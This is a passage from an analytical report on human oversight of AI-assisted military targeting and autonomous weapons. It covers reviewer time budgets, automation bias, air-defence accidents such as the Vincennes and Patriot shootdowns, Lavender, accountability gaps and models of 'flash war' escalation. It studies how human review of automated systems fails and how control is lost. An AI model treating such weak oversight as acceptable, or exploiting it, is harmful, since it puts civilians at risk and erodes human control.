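Each term is the chance of meeting that condition when the earlier ones are met. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.66, so about a third of wrong proposals get through even though every part looks sound. If any term is zero, the product is zero. For example, an extra hour doesn't help a reviewer whose screen shows only a label and a confidence score.

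The information must include something that did not come from the model, such as a recent photograph or the date of the last check against a list of protected places. Competence includes knowing the law, the weapon and the mistakes this software tends to make.

Reviewers need more than a "reject" button to have authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of air traffic controllers who receive advice from AI. They can accept a recommendation, override it, change it, ask someone else to verify it, switch off some of the AI's functions, or refer the problem to technical support. A targeting screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves out most of these options. An unsure reviewer probably needs the option to ask for verification most, but it is hard to use when the queue is long. Reviewers also have less authority if they must explain rejections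 in writing but not approvals.

### The time condition

Five reviewers on 12-hour shifts have a combined 216,000 seconds a day. The table shows how much time that leaves for each proposal, how many words a person could read in that time at the reading speeds used earlier for missile warnings, and how many reviewers a headquarters would need if an adequate check took ten minutes.

| Proposals a day | Time for each with five reviewers | Words a person could read | Reviewers needed for ten-minute checks |
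|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 600 s | 3,350–5,400 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 216 s | 1,200–1,950 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 43 s | 240–390 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 22 s | 120–195 | 139 |

Ten minutes is an assumption. Reviewing a tank in an empty desert may take two minutes, and reviewing a flat in an apartment block may take several hours. The calculation is also optimistic, because it leaves out meals, breaks and handovers and assumes that only one person reads each proposal.

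The larger numbers are plausible. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports Katrina Manson's finding that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target doesn't mean approving a strike on it, and the article doesn't report how many people reviewed the targets. But Manson also describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the machine had flagged each object. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using another system approved its outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

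Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* rejects as a misunderstanding the claim that militaries approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review, and says that people remain indispensable to targeting. The claim it rejects and its own account could both be accurate, for different forces or different stages of the work. Twenty seconds may be enough for final approval of a file that others have studied for hours, but not if each person assumes that someone earlier checked it.

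Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The group presumes that human judgement is unreliable in any less time. Five seconds is about nine times the average choice reaction time, so the rule would prevent purely reflexive approvals. But a person can read only 28 to 45 words in that time, and five reviewers could still approve 43,200 targets a day under the rule.

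### The reviewer's dilemma

The Cipher Brief argues that having a reviewer redo the machine's work defeats much of the purpose of using the machine, but that there is little reason to have a reviewer who does not redo it. Adding reviewers would solve the shortage of time but not this harder problem.

The dilemma is weaker when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Suppose a staff needs ten minutes to assess each of 1,000 vehicles, or about 167 hours in total. Software scans them all in seconds and proposes 20. Giving those 20 the same ten-minute assessment takes 200 minutes, so the review preserves 98 per cent of the time saved. A reviewer who sees only those 20 will not notice a launcher that the software missed, but can still prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle.

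This works only if the proposals are few and the evidence is easy to check. If the software proposes all 1,000 vehicles, review takes as long as the original work. And if the software classifies a convoy as intending to attack, the reviewer may have to repeat the whole analysis to check it.

Reviewers could check only a sample of the proposals. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that a ten-minute check always finds the error. If five reviewers check 360 at random, on average they find about seven of the wrong ones, and the other 13 go ahead. The sample gives an estimate of the software's error rate to within about one percentage point, but a strike can't be undone if the estimate later turns out to be bad. Sampling is more useful if the force holds the entire list until the reviewers finish, and cancels it if they find too many errors. The force then controls the quality of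 the list as a whole, though most of the individual attacks still go unexamined.

Checking by risk does better. If a ranking puts three-quarters of the errors among the 360 riskiest proposals, the reviewers find 15 and miss five. Dropping some checks can also improve the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends risk-based layers of review for AI systems in general, with people approving each decision only where the stakes are high, because approving everything degrades into rubber-stamping. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), on AI agents that do tasks for people, likewise warns that frequent or hurried requests lower the quality of review.

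Someone still has to rank the risks. If the software ranks proposals by its own confidence, its high-confidence mistakes go to the bottom of the list, where nobody reviews them. Outdated data about a school, for example, would probably not lower a model's confidence. A safer ranking uses facts that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as how old the data is, how many people live nearby, and whether the force can reverse the action.

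Reviewers can also test the ranking by checking some of the proposals ranked as safe. Suppose they check the 300 ranked riskiest and find 15 errors, leaving five among the other 700. If they also check a random 60 of those 700 each day, they have a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one error on a given day and about a 96 per cent chance over a week. They would soon learn that the ranking misses errors, but some of the strikes would already have gone ahead.

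Both methods suit work where a force can correct its mistakes, such as disconnecting computers. Neither provides control over individual attacks when the unchecked proposals are strikes on people.

### Three decisions made in advance

A Super-OODA loop may have no approval step to fix, because Raska expects rules set beforehand to govern the action. Whether this pre-authorisation counts as control is the most disputed part of the subject.

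Roorda argues that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly responsible if they use it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss this argument, agree that control can work at a distance but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They quote Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before each use, including the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place, the means of switching it off, and the risk that an enemy has tampered with its software. A general may be unable to assess all this, even if required to.

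Pre-authorisation also loses force with time and distance. Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation always mean less control, because the commander knows less about what the weapon will encounter. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, similarly proposes judging systems by time, geography and discernment. A rough formula shows the effect of time:

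V = (1 − c)^t

*V* is the chance that the commander's original decision still fits the situation after *t* hours, and *c* is the chance in any hour of a change that would have altered that decision.

#### A ship's defence against missiles

A captain who expects an attack switches the ship's guns to automatic. Her reason is to destroy anything about to hit the ship, which is almost the same as the machine's rule to fire at fast objects on a collision course. Few harmless things on the open sea fit that description, so *c* is small.

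Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases in this way. People control them by writing the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate them, and watching for reasons to turn them off. This is meaningful control as long as the captain keeps renewing her decision. It is weaker if she leaves the system on near a busy airport. Such systems have also caused deaths by mistake, as when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

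#### A drone hunting for a day

Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend 24 hours over a town and destroy armed pickup trucks. Scharre and Sayler (2016) similarly describe an autonomous weapon as one that can select its own targets over a wide area according to programmed parameters. The commander wants to stop enemy fighters, but the drone searches for a pattern, and a pickup with a gun on it might belong to a local police force or to fighters who are trying to surrender.

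The town also changes. If the hourly risk *c* is 5 per cent, the original decision has a 95 per cent chance of still being right after one hour, but only 29 per cent after 24. If the commander doubles the area and each half carries that risk, the chance after 24 hours falls to 9 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and a steady hourly risk is a simplification, since markets open and schools close at set times.

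Autonomy also raises a legal problem about what counts as a single attack. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target and to cancel the attack if circumstances call for it. The advocacy group Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets, but worries that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If a drone destroys a truck in the morning and another across town at midnight, calling this a single attack lets one judgement cover events that the commander knew nothing about. On this reading, she controlled the launch and perhaps the first strike, but not the second.

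Tighter limits can restore some control. The commander could restrict the drone to one road for one hour, renew the order only after checking the road again, and program the drone to return if it loses its link. The same drone would need less supervision over an evacuated stretch of front line, because the original decision could go wrong in fewer ways.

#### A force authorised to retaliate

The remaining case is a standing order for a machine to strike back at a list of military targets if sensors detect an attack of a certain size. People chose the targets carefully, and every weapon may hit what they intended, so in a narrow sense their control is excellent.

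In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals, including new ones later, and reliably achieve them. They also point out that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. With automatic retaliation, the government instead keeps lower-level control over which airfield the missiles hit but loses higher-level control over whether to go to war, because it cannot change its mind between the detection and the strike.

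This order also fails to track a government's reasons for striking back, which include whether the attack was deliberate, who ordered it, and whether the other side is already apologising. A sensor can detect the explosions but none of these reasons, and no one can list them all beforehand. A human commander with the same standing order could at least hesitate. So the order does not give humans meaningful control, even if the machine carries it out perfectly.

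Scale also matters. A system that returns fire at a gun that is shelling its base has a short time limit, a known location and a limited aim. If there is no hospital next to the gun, the system is closer to the ship than to a national retaliation plan.

### Who answers for a mistake

An accountability gap exists when a weapon causes wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. This can happen without malice or legally culpable carelessness. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will decide when it is safe to use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so tracing fails.

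Machine learning widens the gap. Responsible Statecraft reports that Laurie Blank of Emory University uses the term "temporal accountability collapse" for classification errors that enter a model during training, years before anyone dies from them. By then it is hard to link the death to the original human mistake.

Coalitions also separate commanders from the people who study a target. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, a commander receives a target recommendation at 2.47 a.m. from a partner country's model. That country's intelligence staff spent 16 hours studying the target's movements, but the commander has met none of them. She will give the order, though the knowledge that could justify it is in the partner country's headquarters.

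A signature on the form gives investigators a name, but it does not close the gap. Blaming a reviewer who had 22 seconds is unfair and leaves the cause of the mistake in place. Investigators should trace responsibility back to whoever assigned five people to 10,000 proposals. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that, legally, a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

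Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators must check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. A commander who cannot find out how the partner's model works therefore has a reason to refuse it before the campaign starts, when she has more than a few minutes to argue.

### Whether a machine could obey the law better

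All of this assumes that a person's judgement is worth having, which may not be true when the person is rushed. Soldiers who storm a room have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a fighter. A machine feels no fear or anger, and engineers can test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing requirement of the law of war. The British doctrine note of 2011 implied that no problem would remain.

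A simple calculation gives this view some support. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 proposals, or 2 per cent, are wrong, and that reviewers with 22 seconds for each proposal catch a tenth of the errors. Then 180 wrong strikes go ahead. If better testing cut the software's error rate to 1.5 per cent, 150 would go ahead without any review. Insisting on hurried review instead of the better software would preserve a procedure but allow 30 more wrong strikes, and people would die as a result.

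But somebody chose to rush the reviewer in this comparison. If 139 reviewers took ten minutes each and caught 80 per cent of the original errors, 40 would remain. The argument is therefore strong only when nobody can give reviewers more time.

Real evidence that machines reduce harm is scarce. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early American use of AI in targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased after the AI was introduced, though this does not prove that AI caused the increase. The Maven system also advised people rather than choosing targets alone, so the case offers little evidence about fully autonomous weapons. Still, it is a reason not to assume that better software automatically means fewer deaths.

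Testing also works better for some legal rules than for others. Engineers can show a model 10,000 images of vehicles and count how many tanks it mistakes for buses, because each image has a right answer. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. As Article 36 points out, nobody can say exactly how much harm is excessive, and legal scholars and governments apply the rule differently. A test could measure how often a machine agrees with a particular panel of lawyers, but someone would still have to choose the panel and take responsibility for that choice.

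## How people supervise fast systems in practice

That comparison used an invented number for the share of errors that hurried reviewers catch. The best evidence on why real reviewers miss errors comes from official accident inquiries, because investigators can compare what a crew remembers with what its computers recorded. But inquiries cover only failures, so they can't show how often supervision works.

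### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He had the ship's data tapes, which recorded what its Aegis system measured each second and which buttons the operators pressed.

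The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that equipment fell over in the control room. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about the last three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

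The tapes showed that the airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and that its transponder, a radio that answers identification queries, sent a civilian code throughout. But the ship's crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them.

The first error came partly from the equipment. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but the device that read transponder codes stayed set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because someone had to move its range setting by hand. Air conditions that day carried signals farther than normal, and Fogarty thought the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and most of the crew accepted the identification.

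After that, several operators' memories of the altitude diverged from the tapes:

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | What an operator later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 nautical miles | 7,000 ft, climbing | 8,000 ft, descending |
| 20 nautical miles | 10,000 ft, climbing | Descending |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft, climbing | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 ft, climbing | 7,800 ft |

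Others in the same room remembered the climb correctly. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, even though some of those warnings addressed it as an Iranian fighter. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The sailor who relayed the air picture reported a rapid descent whenever the voice circuit was free, and was yelling by the end. The captain's chief adviser on air threats could have checked the reports by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed them on and later explained, "I had no reason to doubt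 them." Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude.

Rogers had the authority to hold fire and used it for a while. He had told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited because the ship's sensors had picked up no fighter radar. When an officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. About 18 miles away, the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Sides was outside the gunfight and the airliner was not heading for it. But both ships had about the same amount of time, so a shortage of time can't fully explain why Rogers fired.

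Fogarty found no negligence. He blamed stress, fixation on the gun battle and time pressure, and he held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near the fighting. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal", and censured the adviser who had passed it on. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it changed the outcome, and the defense secretary withdrew the censure on his recommendation. Crowe argued that the aircraft would still have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile" without the F-14 label. He was not a neutral judge, because he had first announced that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor, according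 to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The case is strong evidence against treating human approval as a safeguard in itself, because people approved the attack despite data that contradicted their reasons for it. The ship's automatic mode might not have spared the airliner either, because an operator had entered the track as an assumed enemy, and it might also have met criteria such as speed and direction.

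Blaming "human error" also overlooks the choices of engineers, who left altitude off the main display and built a transponder reader that did not follow the aircraft it was supposed to be reading. Ding (2024) argues that decisions senior procurement officials and contractors made about software development were central to how software contributed to this accident and to the Patriot shootings of 2003.

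### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a display that was wrong. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's display misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the crew. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

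The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it came in to land. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The Patriot crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

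*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures. A crew can follow every rule and still shoot down an ally if the rules don't require it to verify the label on the screen.

In the second shooting, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the investigation's explanation focused on operators at two batteries and its report took more than 20 months to come out.

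The crews' trust was easier to understand than it looks from the outcome. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the total for American units at 11 engagements, of which two were the friendly aircraft. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500, which sounds close to perfect. Yet enemy missiles were so rare that the same two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the engagements. An operator could watch the system treat thousands of friendly aircraft correctly and still face an alarm with a substantial chance of being false. (The count covers only engagements that went ahead, so it doesn't show how many false alarms crews rejected.)

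Hawley studied the shootings for the Army Research Laboratory at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who was worried by what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators were not taught this in training. The Army drilled crews in routines and put inexperienced people in key posts. Over 25 years, as engineers added automation, the crew's job had gradually changed from operating a weapon to supervising one, and training had not kept up. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft.

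The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over a largely automatic system. Hawley quotes its further advice that crews should practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". This practice matters at least as much as control, because the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control and still reached the wrong conclusion.

Mistakes of this kind have continued since 2003. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the cases above together with the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covers a more recent case, in which a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own fighters.

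### Lavender and other AI-assisted targeting

Unlike air-defence crews, people who review lists of targets usually work to a deadline that their own headquarters set. The best-known reports of hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew about one identification in ten was wrong.

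The Israeli military denied this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute remains unresolved because the officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the approvals.

If the officers' account is right, an error rate of one in ten would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male could spare only the women among them. A man the system had confused with a militant of the same name would pass that check whether the reviewer had 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The short review time matters less than the narrow question reviewers had to answer. The officers also described commanders demanding more and more targets. A faster computer does not create that pressure, but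 it makes it easier to apply.

Secondary accounts often attribute strikes to AI on little evidence. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) includes a table that lists a false-positive rate of 10 to 20 per cent for Lavender, with no indication of who measured it. In the same table, he blames automated analysis of movement patterns for an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 that killed ten civilians, but the US Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike, publicly blamed confirmation bias and poor communication between people. Mackiewicz also includes the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, which he attributes to wrong coordinates. Wrong coordinates send a weapon to the wrong building however carefully someone chose the target, so this case is not evidence about AI's ability to choose targets.

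Admiral Cooper said that people made the final decisions in the 2026 war with Iran, but American commanders have not published how long reviewers spent on each target or how many proposals they rejected. Without the number of rejections, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers approved proposals because they were good or approved everything without careful review.

Keating attributes the strike on the school in Minab to outdated data in Maven. This is a press account of a likely cause, not an official finding. If it is correct, the intelligence was at fault, and not necessarily the software that ranked or recommended targets. Old entries misled planners long before AI, and even a careful reviewer who checks the same entry will confirm the mistake. Software may still make such errors worse by proposing a target based on an old entry before anyone has a reason to recheck it.

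The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, also known only from the press, is a more hopeful case. Officials caught the error because they rechecked the basis for the report, and they had time to do so because a boarding takes far longer to mount than a missile takes to arrive. The check came very late, but it is evidence that human review can work when somebody doubts the finished report.

### Experiments on automation bias

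Experiments can separate causes that occur together in accidents, although the participants have much less at stake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports what is probably the largest experiment in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could do harm, but the sample represented the general public, so it doesn't show how a trained air-defence crew behaves.

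Older research did test professionals. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put experienced airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false automated warning of an engine fire, which their other instruments contradicted. Every pilot who faced it shut the engine down, although in interviews the pilots had said that a warning message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Expertise, good intentions and training that emphasised checking evidently did not guarantee that they would check the warning.

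Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the effect in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using students and a simplified flight task. Some students had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who watched the same gauges without an aid. The aid helped when it worked, but students who had it missed more events when it failed because they had stopped checking the gauges themselves.

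Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect the same process in war. They argue that trust grows with continuous use until people hand over responsibility and turn their attention elsewhere, and they advise designers to assume that any handover is total. They did not measure this, and "total" is too strong, since the American crews in 2003 queried the Tornado's transponder before they fired.

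A more recent experiment comes closer to the decision to use force. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed 558 people a quick series of images and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire a drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell substantially. The images went by too fast for people to be certain, which probably made the advice more attractive. The researchers did not test a slower version, so they can't say how much of the deference came from haste. The participants were students and online volunteers, and officers who know the effects of a missile strike may be harder to sway.

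### What improves review

Adding a second person to monitor an automated system does not reliably prevent errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. On the Vincennes, most of the people in the room accepted one operator's label for the aircraft.

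In the same experiment, participants who had been taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many events that the machine did not report. Reviewers who have learned to question what is on the screen still need another source of information to notice what is missing from it.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A plausible explanation can still persuade someone to accept a wrong answer, particularly if they have only 20 seconds to read it.

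There is better evidence for forcing people to think before they accept a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on how to make meals healthier. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a headquarters that chooses software by its users' ratings will tend to reject them. Choosing ingredients is very different from choosing targets, but in both tasks, people who have already seen a machine's answer plausibly judge the evidence in light of it.

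Showing uncertainty helps with part of the problem. In a 2020 experiment, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve the final decisions, which also depended on whether people had information the model lacked. A confidence score would have been of limited use to the Patriot crew, because their software applied overly broad criteria and a score computed from the same criteria could have been high. A warning that the system was known to confuse aircraft with missiles would have given the crew new information, which the Army already had from its own tests.

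### How much of the problem is speed

The Tornado case is the clearest example of speed as a cause of error. The crew had a minute to decide, and the board of inquiry thought that waiting longer would probably have been enough to correct the aircraft's label. The crew could have waited without knowing that the aircraft was friendly, but they needed training that made waiting an option and a rule that balanced the risk to the battery against the risk to an ally.

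The most important check on the Vincennes would have taken a second or two. At 380 knots the airliner covered more than six nautical miles a minute, so Rogers could not delay his decision for long and had no time to question each person who reported to him. He had to rely on his crew's summary, which was wrong because the crew expected an attack and had a gunfight to manage. A crew in a quieter control room might well have got it right in the same seven minutes, as the crew of the Sides did.

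The simulator results support the same conclusion. The pilots had instruments that contradicted the alarm, and the students had gauges they could read, but neither group saw a reason to check them. This kind of trust builds up over months of good performance by the system, so a supervisor can be prone to error long before an emergency that leaves too little time to recover.

These findings don't show how many errors reviewers miss at 20 seconds or at ten minutes, but they suggest that reviewers need some minimum amount of time, which depends on the evidence they have to examine. Having less than that seems to be enough on its own to make review fail. Extra time beyond the minimum seems to help only reviewers who have independent evidence, habitually use it and have commanders who accept a refusal. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, their commanders could have given reviewers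 the minimum time by approving fewer strikes, but chose to ask for more strikes.

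## Escalation between automated forces

The Vincennes and a Patriot battery each shot down an aircraft by mistake, the first an airliner, Iran Air 655, and the second an allied Tornado. Neither mistake drew automatic return fire, so each ended with the missiles the crew had already launched. A mistaken shot at an enemy whose weapons fire automatically could draw return fire before anyone on either side noticed the mistake.

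### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, has done much to spread the term "flash war". In Foreign Policy (2018), he adapted it from "flash crash", a sudden plunge in a financial market that trading programs cause or deepen by reacting to each other. He pointed out that exchanges can halt trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such fail-safe. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he raised the danger as a question rather than predicting it.

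*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how a flash war might start. In a severe political crisis, two rivals deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. A swarm that waits for orders may lose its drones before it can use them, so its software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack by dodging or firing. The software in one swarm then misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket motor. That swarm fires, the other responds, and the crisis becomes a battle. Neither armed force could have rehearsed this, because neither can test its software against the software the enemy will actually use.

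Four things have to be true for this to happen:

- Opposing systems react to each other's actions.
- At least some reactions are stronger than the actions that provoked them.
- The exchange moves faster than people can notice it and intervene.
- Nothing else halts it.

Altmann and Sauer, members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but they accept that the escalation mechanism requires both sides to have them. The war with Iran could not test it because only one side was fighting that way.

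In White's scenario, a sensor glitch or a planted false signal leads one country's system to predict an attack with high confidence and strike first, which triggers an equally automatic response from the rival. The machines would need permission to attack based on a prediction, whereas Altmann and Sauer's swarms need only permission to shoot back.

### How an exchange grows or fades

How strongly each side responds and how quickly it responds are separate matters, and a simple model keeps them apart. Suppose the first act has size a(0), measured in drones launched, for example, and each side answers with *g* times the last act. After *n* replies the size is

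a(n) = a(0) × gⁿ

If *g* is 1.2, each reply is 20 per cent larger than the act before it, and the 26th reply is more than a hundred times the size of the first act. Reaching that point takes 52 seconds if each reply takes two seconds, and 26 hours if each takes an hour. If *g* is 0.9, the 26th reply is about 6 per cent of the size of the first act, and the acts never total more than ten times the first, however fast the two sides respond.

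| Each reply compared with the last act (*g*) | Replies until an act is 100 times the first | At 2 seconds a reply | At 1 hour a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never; the exchange fades | – | – |
| 1 | Never; it continues at the same size | – | – |
| 1.05 | 95 | 3 min 10 s | 4 days |
| 1.2 | 26 | 52 s | 26 hours |
| 1.5 | 12 | 24 s | 12 hours |
| 2 | 7 | 14 s | 7 hours |

The response rule therefore determines whether a conflict grows, but people's ability to stop it depends on how fast the replies come. Suppose two governments need 30 minutes to notice an exchange, contact each other and order a halt. If *g* is 1.2 and replies come an hour apart, they can stop the conflict before the first reply. If replies come every five minutes, the acts will have tripled in size by the time the governments order a halt. At two seconds a reply, there would be time for 900 replies, but both sides would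 have run out of weapons long before the halt.

An exchange between automated systems can escalate slowly and still get out of hand if nobody is watching it. Altmann and Sauer cite an out-of-print biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that one seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the other seller's, while the other seller's software stayed just below the first. Each round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27. At one round a day, a $50 book would take about 55 days to reach $23.7 million. Either seller could have stepped in at any time during those weeks, and eventually one did. Nobody had bought the book, so the escalation did no harm.

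The two sides in a conflict may also follow different rules. If A answers each attack with 1.2 times its force and B with 0.8 times, each full round multiplies the exchange by 0.96, so it slowly fades. B can stop the growth without A's agreement by keeping its own multiplier below about 0.83. But B must then always hit back less hard than A hit it, which its government may find difficult to explain at home.

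Sensor errors can undo restraint of this kind. A machine responds to its sensor readings, which may differ from what the enemy did. Suppose both sides set their systems to respond with 0.9 times the strength of the last act, but each system overestimates that strength by 20 per cent. The real multiplier is then 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08, and the responses grow a hundredfold after 60 replies, which takes two minutes at two seconds a reply.

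Exact retaliation has a similar weakness. Feldman and colleagues discuss automated counter-attacks on computer networks and cite Robert Axelrod's 1981 finding that tit-for-tat is a robust way to get an opponent to cooperate. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, then copies the opponent's last move. In the model, *g* is then exactly 1, so an exchange that starts by accident neither grows nor ends, and each side can truthfully claim that it is only repaying the other. If the players tend to overestimate the last blow, the exchange grows. Feldman and colleagues also say that government procedures for answering physical attacks are too slow for cyberattacks, so they expect pressure for systems that respond by reflex.

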